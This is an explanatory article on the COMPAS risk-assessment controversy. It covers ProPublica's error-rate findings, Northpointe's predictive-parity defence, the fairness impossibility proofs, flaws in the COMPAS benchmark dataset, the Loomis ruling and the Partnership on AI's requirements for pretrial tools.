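# The Legacy of the COMPAS Controversy for Algorithmic Fairness and AI Governance

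## What did ProPublica find, and why did both sides have a case?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that courts, jails and probation services in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. The dispute has since figured in research on fair algorithms, policy on risk assessment, and arguments between people who work on AI ethics and those who work on AI safety. It has lasted partly because both claims are true of the same data, and elementary probability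 is enough to explain why.

### The tool and its uses

Northpointe (2011) described COMPAS as a web-based instrument that assesses an offender's risk of reoffending and "criminogenic needs", meaning circumstances such as drug use that may contribute to crime and that supervision might address. The questionnaire has 137 questions on matters such as criminal history, social environment and attitudes, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a New Mexico jail. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant classed the great majority of the items as needs factors that play no role in the risk prediction. The company also maintains, in *Risk/Needs Assessments*, that the calculation does not use race. That is a fair point against the claim that the formula contains a term for race, but it does not settle the dispute,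 because a score that never uses race can still be wrong more often for one group than for another.

The risk score runs from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Elsewhere, judges see them at sentencing. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) is a manual on including COMPAS results in the report a judge reads before sentencing. In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) name New York, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, California and Florida among the states where judges receive COMPAS predictions. Angwin and colleagues listed nine states that gave judges risk assessments at sentencing, though their list also covers tools other than COMPAS.

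### How ProPublica built its data

ProPublica's reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Their companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the procedure. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people with a pretrial assessment. Then they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, through 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75 per cent were matched incorrectly.

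ProPublica counted a person as a reoffender if they were charged within two years with an offence committed after the one that led to their COMPAS screening. It excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. This definition measures new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. The two-year window came from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. After the reporters removed everyone with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 people remained, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

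### What the figures showed

For its main comparison, ProPublica combined the medium and high labels, so "high risk" in the figures below means a score of 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| False positive rate (high-risk label among those who did not reoffend) | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
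| False negative rate (low-risk label among those who did reoffend) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Share of high-risk labels that proved correct | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica's case rests on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly labelled a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants low-risk.

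Angwin and colleagues opened their story with one such pair. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, scored 8 after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. The pair illustrates the error rates, but any imperfect tool will produce pairs like it, so the main evidence for ProPublica's accusation of bias is the table.

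Differences in age and criminal history account for part of the gap between Black and white defendants, but a sizeable part remains. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested this on the same data. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the ratio fell to 1.72.

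### Northpointe's reply

The company published a technical report in 2016 and summarised it on a web page, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. There it accuses the reporters of several technical errors, including misspecified regression models, but its main complaint is that they chose statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates. A judge who looks at a score does not yet know who will reoffend, and so needs to know how often a high-risk label turns out to be right. The last row of the table shows that this rate is nearly the same for both groups, 63 per cent and 59 per cent. Equality on this measure is called predictive parity.

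A closely related property, calibration, requires the same agreement at every score, not just above one cut-off. COMPAS is roughly calibrated too. Sam Corbett-Davies and three co-authors, writing in The Washington Post (2016), found that among defendants who scored a seven, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had pooled medium and high scores, which it said inflated the false positive rate. Pooling does raise the rate, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, the false positive rates were still 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the gap with pooled scores, but larger as a ratio. Chouldechova also found a marked imbalance at other cut-offs.

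ProPublica's other reply was weaker. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited likelihood ratios, which measure how far a high-risk label should shift one's estimate of a person's risk: 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But in their own table, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants. The ratios show that the label raises the estimate more for white defendants, who start from a lower base rate and end up with nearly the same likelihood of reoffending.

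The company has not changed its position. The Making of Race's *Case Study*, a university teaching text on the dispute, lists equivant's 2024 document *Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument* as the company's account of why it considers the instrument fair. An equivant product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*, calls COMPAS "nationally validated", which here means that its scores predict reoffending. ProPublica also found that they do to a degree, with high scorers 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as low scorers. A tool can be validated in this sense and still have the error rates in the table.

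### Why the two standards collide

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them reoffend and (1−p)N do not. The tool produces FPR × (1−p)N false alarms, where FPR is the false positive rate, and (1−FNR) × pN correct alarms, where FNR is the false negative rate. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. The ratio of false alarms to correct ones must then equal (1−PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova put at the centre of her paper:

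FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

With the Broward figures it reads:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

These are the false positive rates that ProPublica published. Suppose someone adjusted COMPAS so that both groups had the whole sample's PPV (61 per cent) and false negative rate (37 per cent). The second and third factors would then be the same for both groups, but the first would still differ because it depends only on the base rate. The false positive rates would be about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. As long as the base rates differ and some high-risk labels are wrong, a tool with equal PPV must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

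PPV and both error rates could not all be equal across the two groups, so Chouldechova worked through the options. One is to keep PPV equal and equalise the false positive rates by flagging fewer Black defendants. On the Broward data, that would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70 per cent, and the tool would miss roughly 1,300 of the 1,901 who reoffended instead of 532. Another is to keep PPV equal and equalise the false negative rates, which leaves the false positive rates unequal. The third, which she thought preferable in at least some cases, is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, a high-risk label would be correct for about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who received it and 59 per cent of the white defendants. The label would then imply a different likelihood of reoffending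 depending on the defendant's race, which Northpointe said a fair score must avoid.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, for scores that state a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.6, 60 per cent reoffend.
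- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold in only two cases. Either the tool predicts perfectly, or the two groups have equal base rates.

In the proof, x is the average score of a group's non-reoffenders, y is the average score of its reoffenders, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. Calibration implies that a group's scores add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Dividing by the group's size gives (1−p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For Broward that would mean x = 1.059 × (1−y) and also x = 0.649 × (1−y), and both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the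 two equations are identical and the conflict disappears, though the simplest solution then gives everybody the same score, which is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool that almost meets all three conditions must be almost perfect or face almost equal base rates. The result does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a court that dropped the software and relied on a judge's own estimates of risk would face the same conflict.

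### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that certain quantities cannot all be equal, but it does not establish which standard a court should prefer. Which inequality is morally worse depends on what happens to people after they are scored, which the proof does not cover. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

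Chouldechova analyzed a simple rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. The analysis showed that, among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the label added 30 days in jail, the 21-percentage-point gap in Broward would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended spent, on average, over six more days in jail than their white counterparts. This is a strong reason to care about error rates in bail and sentencing, but a much weaker one where the label brings help. Federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a person with a wrongly low score may miss out on help.

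Predictive parity also has a practical justification. If the same label meant a 70 per cent risk for one group and 59 per cent for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret it differently according to race, and few people who object to COMPAS would want that. *Reevaluating COMPAS* discusses another standard, proposed by Eva (2022), who argues that calibration is not enough and that a fair tool must at least satisfy "base rate tracking", which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates.

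The theorem shows that some imbalance was unavoidable given the base rates and roughly equal PPV, but not that the gap ProPublica found, 45 per cent against 23, was the smallest achievable. Using the same Broward data, Engel and colleagues found that COMPAS predictions lean towards jailing defendants over releasing them, and proposed a correction that both raised overall accuracy and reduced the bias against Black defendants.

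## How far did "Machine Bias" shape research on algorithmic fairness?

When ProPublica published "Machine Bias" in May 2016, computer scientists had already been publishing on algorithmic fairness for at least eight years and had held two workshops on it. The article gave them a famous example and a free dataset, and the dataset's influence is easier to trace.

### Before the article

Researchers were trying to define fairness in numbers before machine learning took up the subject. A session listed in ACM FAccT's *Implications and Translation Tutorials*, from the field's 2019 conference, covered more than half a century of such definitions in education, hiring and economics. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counts papers from 2008 and 2009 among the seminal computer science works on fairness. These papers came out of data mining, the search for patterns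 in large sets of records. The researchers worried that a program trained on past decisions would learn any discrimination in those decisions, and they tested their ideas on income and credit data.

The FAT/ML workshops (short for fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning) began in Montreal on 12 December 2014, as part of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Earlier that year, a White House review of "big data" had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and had asked for more technical expertise to prevent this. "Our workshop takes up this call," the organisers, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, wrote in the NeurIPS abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. They asked how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, and how to define fairness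 formally, which are roughly the questions people were asking about COMPAS two years later.

The field was still small. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who had left a job in 2011 to study such questions, wrote that she was "super excited that this workshop happened at all" in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014). The third FAT/ML workshop met in New York on 18 November 2016, six months after *Machine Bias*, and its *Call for Papers* (FAT/ML, 2016) already described "a growing community of researchers and practitioners". By the fifth, in Stockholm, the organisers were naming recidivism prediction alongside loan approval as a typical critical use of machine learning (FAT/ML, 2018).

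### The first FAT* conference

A better candidate for ProPublica's influence is the conference that grew out of these workshops less than two years after the article. FAT* met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers, 6 tutorials and over 450 attendees. (The asterisk is a wildcard, to show that the subject had become wider than machine learning. The conference became ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting.)

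The conference's founders described its origins differently. In a press release that ACM FAccT still publishes, they wrote that it built on the success of FAT/ML and of similar workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. The researcher danah boyd, who co-chaired the track for social science, law and policy, likewise described a new conference emerging "after multiple years as a workshop". Neither text mentions ProPublica or COMPAS. The publicity around COMPAS may still have contributed, since organisers have an obvious reason to stress their own earlier events, but the claim that it did needs other evidence.

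PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) offers a little evidence that "Machine Bias" influenced research. Judging by their titles, one of the 17 papers concerned criminal risk assessment and another predictive policing, while three were about recommender systems and two about online advertising. Chouldechova, whose formula explains the Broward figures, shared a best-paper award for a study of risk scores at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Counting by title misses any paper that tests a general method on COMPAS data, so the count of one is a minimum.

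By early 2018, ProPublica's dataset had enough users to be worth a tutorial. The ACM FAccT programme includes one on pretrial detention by the statistician Kristian Lum, the public defender Elizabeth Bender and Terrence Wilkerson, who had spent two years in jail awaiting trial on false accusations. They designed it for quantitative researchers who were working with ProPublica's data, or similar data, and wanted to understand the legal process that had produced it.

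The same conference also produced a famous study unrelated to courts, *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems for classifying faces performed worst on darker-skinned women. Some of the companies responded by improving their products. According to Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, part of the audience saw this as a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate a better tool for automated surveillance. Benthall's own complaint was that well-meaning people were looking for "technical band-aids" for systemic social and economic problems.

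Some accounts of the field's origins leave out criminal justice. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro), for example, traces AI ethics to studies of discrimination in face analysis, health care and search. But the studies it cites date from 2018 and 2019, so they, like ProPublica's article, came too late to explain a workshop that began in 2014.

### What can be counted

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a survey from within the conference's own community, sorted the 224 papers published there from 2018 to 2021 by topic, allowing more than one topic per paper. Fairness came up in 69 per cent, and transparency and accountability in 26 per cent each. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and few with whether a procedure was fair. ProPublica also framed its story around unequal outcomes. But the White House and the first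 FAT/ML workshop had already framed the problem as discrimination, so the article at most reinforced an existing habit.

Laufer and colleagues also recorded which datasets papers used. Of the 75 papers that relied on an off-the-shelf dataset, 13 (17.3 per cent) used COMPAS. Those 13 made up about 6 per cent of all the papers the conference published in those years. Only Adult, a set of US census records from 1994, was used more often, in 14 papers.

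The firmest evidence of the influence of "Machine Bias" on research comes from a broader survey by Fabris and colleagues, which covered seven large conferences and more than twenty workshops between 2014 and June 2021. It found 558 articles on fairness and 226 datasets, over a hundred of which appeared only once. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit, a file of bank loans from the 1970s, in 35. About one fairness article in seven therefore used ProPublica's data, even though the data did not exist for more than two years of the period.

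The growth of the conference is much weaker evidence, though it looks impressive. Silva's counts for FAccT are:

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 70 |
| 2021 | 74 |
| 2022 | 174 |
| 2023 | 144 |
| 2024 | 167 |
| 2025 | 206 |

FAccT grew nearly threefold, but so did the ten conferences in Silva's sample taken together, which went from 6,946 papers to 20,160 over the same years. Most of them are general venues for machine learning or language processing. FAccT's growth can therefore be explained by the growth of the field, without any effect from COMPAS.

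The investigation's influence on theory is harder to quantify. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan credits it with "copious academic debate" about whether unequal error rates matter. His *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) cites a dozen works from that debate, from Northpointe's reply and the impossibility proofs to later work in law and philosophy. The influence here seems clear enough, because the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe gave the mathematics its purpose.

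### A benchmark with faults

Researchers who invent a method for making predictions fairer need to show that it beats older ones, usually by running them all on the same data, called a benchmark. The COMPAS data became a benchmark partly because ProPublica put its files online for anyone to use. *It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 paper by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, describes how peer review then encouraged researchers to use it. Machine-learning conferences give authors less than a week to answer reviewers, who may ask for another experiment, and an author in a hurry picks a free dataset about people that comes with demographic labels. Once an influential paper has used the dataset, later papers repeat the experiment for comparison, and anyone who leaves it out risks rejection.

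A processing error inflated the reoffending rate in ProPublica's main file, and nobody seems to have noticed for three years. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, reported it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters correctly dropped such people if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. As a result, 998 of the 3,251 reoffenders in the file should not have been there. Removing them lowers the reoffending rate for both groups.

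| | Black defendants, published | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, published | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Share of high-risk labels that proved correct | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the error does not change ProPublica's central finding. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect them. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the rest. Northpointe's defense is slightly weaker after the correction. The gap between Black and white defendants in the share of high-risk labels that were correct widens from about 4 percentage points to 6, and about half of the high-risk labels given to white defendants are wrong. Northpointe's analysts had used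 the same file for their rebuttal and also missed the error.

The file causes more problems for people who use it to train new models. A model will learn that reoffending is more common than it was. Everyone in the file with a screening date after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender, so a model given that date can classify those 998 cases correctly from the date alone.

Dropping 998 rows fixes that problem, but Bao and colleagues also raise objections that cleaning the data cannot resolve. New charges are an imperfect proxy for new crimes because they depend on where and whom the police choose to arrest. Records of prior arrests have the same flaw. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who could infer little from a Black man's three prior arrests, because the police constantly arrested Black men over trivial things, but a good deal from a white man's. Selection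 is also a problem, since a court can only find out whether someone reoffends before trial if it releases them. If arrests are skewed in this way, an algorithm with equal error rates on the COMPAS data may still have unequal error rates in reality. The objection applies to both sides of the original dispute, because ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive parity are both calculated as if new charges accurately recorded new crimes.

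There was also cruder misuse. One of the team had reviewed several manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as "positive". Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a generic test for new methods, and to use well-designed simulations if they had no real interest in courts. They wanted anyone who still used the data to work with criminal justice researchers and be modest about what their results implied. The criticism came from within the field, as one of Bao's co-authors, Lum, had co-taught the 2018 tutorial on pretrial detention.

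Few researchers seem to have taken the advice. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found COMPAS in 30 of the studies it reviewed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) observes that most researchers still test their methods on one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit. Its own eight evaluations also include COMPAS. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) used COMPAS to test a new kind of general-purpose model for tables of data, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) calls it one of three "well-established benchmarks". Most strikingly, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) described its datasets, including COMPAS, as needing no further cleaning for fairness research, six years after Barenstein's correction.

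How much this matters depends on a paper's aim. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses COMPAS and three other datasets to confirm that an equation relating accuracy to several measures of unfairness holds in real samples. Such an equation should hold whether or not the police arrested the right people. In *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues accept the objections of Bao and colleagues and use the data only for technical comparison, which seems defensible. The objections are much more serious for a paper that relies on the same data to claim a fairer way to predict recidivism.

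### Was racial disparity the right question?

Narayanan, who helped build the field, criticizes the question that researchers were trying to answer in all this work. He taught the tutorial "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics" at the first FAT* conference and later wrote a textbook on fairness with Barocas and Hardt. In the essay, he calls writing the textbook "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". The essay dates from August 2025 and was published in 2026 in a collection of debates on the ethics of AI.

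Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A court that detains people before trial because of their predicted risk is jailing them for something they have not done. Some legal scholars object that this fails to respect people as responsible agents, whatever their race. Others object that defendants cannot easily understand or challenge a score, or that jailing many people from one neighbourhood harms everyone who lives there. Narayanan takes no side on whether such detention is legitimate, but argues that reporters, academics and campaigners all took the racial gap as their main subject, and that this framing then spread from criminal justice to hiring, education and welfare.

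Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied the neglected question of how much risk justifies detention. They asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, the researchers concluded, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If that is right, equal error rates would not have justified using COMPAS to detain anyone.

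Narayanan thinks disparity became the main focus of fairness research because it suited everyone involved. Computer scientists got a clean mathematical problem, and legal scholars got new puzzles under existing discrimination law. Journalists got a story that needed no explaining, and companies could accept demands for technical adjustments far more easily than demands for reform.

On this view, the movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. The main example is hiring software. Vendors now advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products can predict job performance. One such tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video. An audit that compares groups would not detect this. In the Netherlands,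 the worst harm came from a system that helped to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data, with no chance to appeal. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan considers this a failure of procedure, which a statistical definition of fairness does not address.

Narayanan concedes some successes. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, though later research has questioned the result. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased tool for screening CVs, and police in the UK altered a risk assessment tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. None of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, in some cases, legal action or the threat of it. Narayanan calls the fairness community's persistence in applying that pressure "a notable achievement".

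The verdict rests on examples, not a count of harms prevented or missed, and the charge that one question displaced another is even harder to prove. Counts by Laufer and colleagues confirm that group disparities dominated the research. But the one paper on criminal risk assessment at the first FAT* conference, by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, questioned the assumptions behind risk assessment itself, and Narayanan agrees that there has been plenty of such work. It is also not obvious that computer scientists would have given more attention to the justice of pretrial detention if ProPublica had never published, since they might have gone on studying credit data.

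Narayanan does not conclude that error rates are worthless. The textbook defended them as a meaningful measure, provided that people treat every measure of fairness as a sign that the whole system of decisions may be discriminating, and never as a constraint for the software to satisfy. Treating the gap in Broward County as a symptom gives people a reason to look at how the police make arrests and what judges do with the scores, whereas people who treat it as a constraint can close it by moving the cut-off for one group, without learning anything about either.

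## What did the controversy change in policy and in the courts?

On 13 July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that a judge may consult COMPAS when sentencing someone, provided that the judge also receives a written list of the tool's weaknesses. The justices cited ProPublica's findings but made only a modest change.

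### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A COMPAS assessment in his presentence report rated him high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

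Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so he could not check whether his score was accurate. He also objected that the score rested on data about other people and took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and could dispute the score itself. It also said that a judge who weighs the score with other evidence is still sentencing an individual, and that treating men and women separately makes the predictions more accurate. The reply on secrecy is the weakest, because a defendant who confirms that he has 12 previous arrests still does not know how much they added to his score.

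Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice, because a judge who refuses to divert someone over a high score has in effect used the score to imprison them.

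Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must also carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
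- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- COMPAS was meant for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

ProPublica's reporting contributed to the court's warning about minority offenders. The justices cited both of its articles and described the unequal error rates, but noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis and that they were not endorsing any study. None of Loomis's three arguments was about race, and the lawyers had argued the case in April, before the articles appeared. But the court also cited research from 2008 and 2015 that raised similar concerns, so it might have included the warning without ProPublica's articles.

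Both sides could find support in the ruling. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the need for warning labels, whereas equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The justices let Loomis's sentence stand. The trial judge had not seen most of the warnings but said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

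Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" and objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe, even though neither side's lawyers could explain how COMPAS worked.

### The Partnership on AI's report

The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019, was the most detailed response from AI researchers. The Partnership is a non-profit coalition of more than 80 members, including technology companies, civil society groups and academic laboratories. Its staff wrote the report with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations, and presented it as an account of views widely held among AI researchers, not as the position of any one member.

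California's Senate Bill 10, passed in 2018, prompted the work. It would have abolished money bail and required courts to use risk assessment tools when deciding whom to detain before trial. The Partnership considered these tools basic forms of AI, though most are much simpler than modern neural networks. It soon widened the project to cover their use across the country.

The report discusses COMPAS throughout, although COMPAS did not prompt it. The staff named the tool and its maker, used two questions from its questionnaire as examples of proxies for race, and cited ProPublica's error rates alongside the impossibility proofs. They also credited ProPublica's dataset with "much of the technical research literature on fairness" of the previous two years, and counted 154 academic citations to it. This may overstate the dataset's role, since the survey by Fabris and colleagues found that about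 one in seven fairness articles used it.

The report sets out ten requirements that a jurisdiction should meet before it uses these tools any further:

| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Valid and unbiased predictions | 1. Training data must measure the intended variables. 2. Developers must measure and mitigate bias. 3. Tools must not merge distinct predictions into one score. |
| Scores that people can understand | 4. Predictions, and the way the tool makes them, must be easy to interpret. 5. Tools should state how confident each prediction is. 6. Users must attend training on the tools' nature and limits. |
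| Public control | 7. Policymakers must ensure that the tools reflect public policy goals. 8. Designs and training data must be open to research and criticism. 9. Tools must keep records that let defendants challenge a score. 10. Jurisdictions must evaluate, monitor and audit tools in use. |

Several of these requirements address specific failures. Many pretrial tools combine the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest into a single score (requirement 3), although a text message reminder may prevent a missed date but is unlikely to prevent a new crime. Scores can also be easy to misread (requirement 4). On one five-point scale, a judge might assume that the top level meant a risk of 80 to 100 per cent, but only 35 per cent of defendants at that level missed court or were rearrested before trial.

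The Partnership on AI's Requirement 8 goes much further than the Loomis ruling. The court let Wisconsin keep using a secret formula as long as judges knew it was secret, whereas the Partnership wanted governments to stop using any tool whose maker relies on trade secrecy to prevent scrutiny. The Partnership also doubted the value of the court's warnings. Judges may stop noticing a paragraph that appears at the top of every report, and the warnings do not explain what to do with a score that might be wrong.

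The Partnership called the ten requirements "largely unfulfilled" and did not believe any existing tool would meet proper standards on all of them. It thought that meeting the training data requirement would take major new data collection.

### Arrests are not crimes

A judge deciding whether to detain someone as dangerous wants to know whether that person will commit a serious crime. No dataset records who commits such crimes, so developers of risk assessment tools use arrests or charges instead. Bao and colleagues objected that these partly reflect police decisions.

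*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes how a tool that predicts rearrest fairly can still be unfair as a predictor of reoffending. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, and that the police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a third in the second. The records will show 150 reoffenders per 1,000 people in the first and 100 in the second. A tool trained on these records will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as 50 per cent riskier, and its predictions will look accurate when checked against the same records. The paper offers a way to calculate how large the distortion in the records would have to be to overturn a finding about a tool's fairness, and applies it to COMPAS.

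Comparing people with similar arrest records does not solve the problem. If two defendants have three arrests each, but one belongs to a group whose offences less often lead to arrest, that person has probably committed more crimes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) shows how such a comparison can make a tool seem less biased than it is. It proposes estimating arrest rates for each group and type of crime from national surveys of victims and drug users, then dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate. Ten arrests at a rate of one in five, for example, imply about 50 crimes.

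The size of the distortion depends on the crime. The Partnership's staff noted that banks report nearly all robberies, so the records for that crime are probably close to accurate. Arrests for marijuana possession are a much worse guide, because Black Americans are far more likely than white Americans to be arrested for it despite similar rates of use. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites earlier work by Beck and Blumstein, which concluded that arrests for violent offences could be an almost racially unbiased guide to who commits them. If so, a tool that predicted only violent crime would suffer less from this problem than one that predicts any new charge. But arrests for violent offences are relatively rare, so developers would have fewer cases to learn from, and high accuracy could mean little. If only 1 per cent of people went on to commit a violent crime, a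 tool that predicted that nobody would do so would be right 99 per cent of the time.

The Partnership on AI proposed that developers use surveys of victims and offenders to reweight arrest data, though it knew of no tool built this way. It also proposed that researchers agree on a method for checking whether the reweighting had worked.

### Does correcting bias cost accuracy?

The second requirement, on bias in the model itself, would matter even if the records were perfect. The Partnership illustrated this with car insurance. People who often drive to parties tend to drive at night and to have more accidents. An insurer that records night driving, but not parties, will charge night-shift workers more, although their work does not make them dangerous. Similarly, a questionnaire that asks whether a defendant's friends have arrest records, as COMPAS does, can penalise people for where they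 live and, indirectly, for their race, even if race is deleted from the data.

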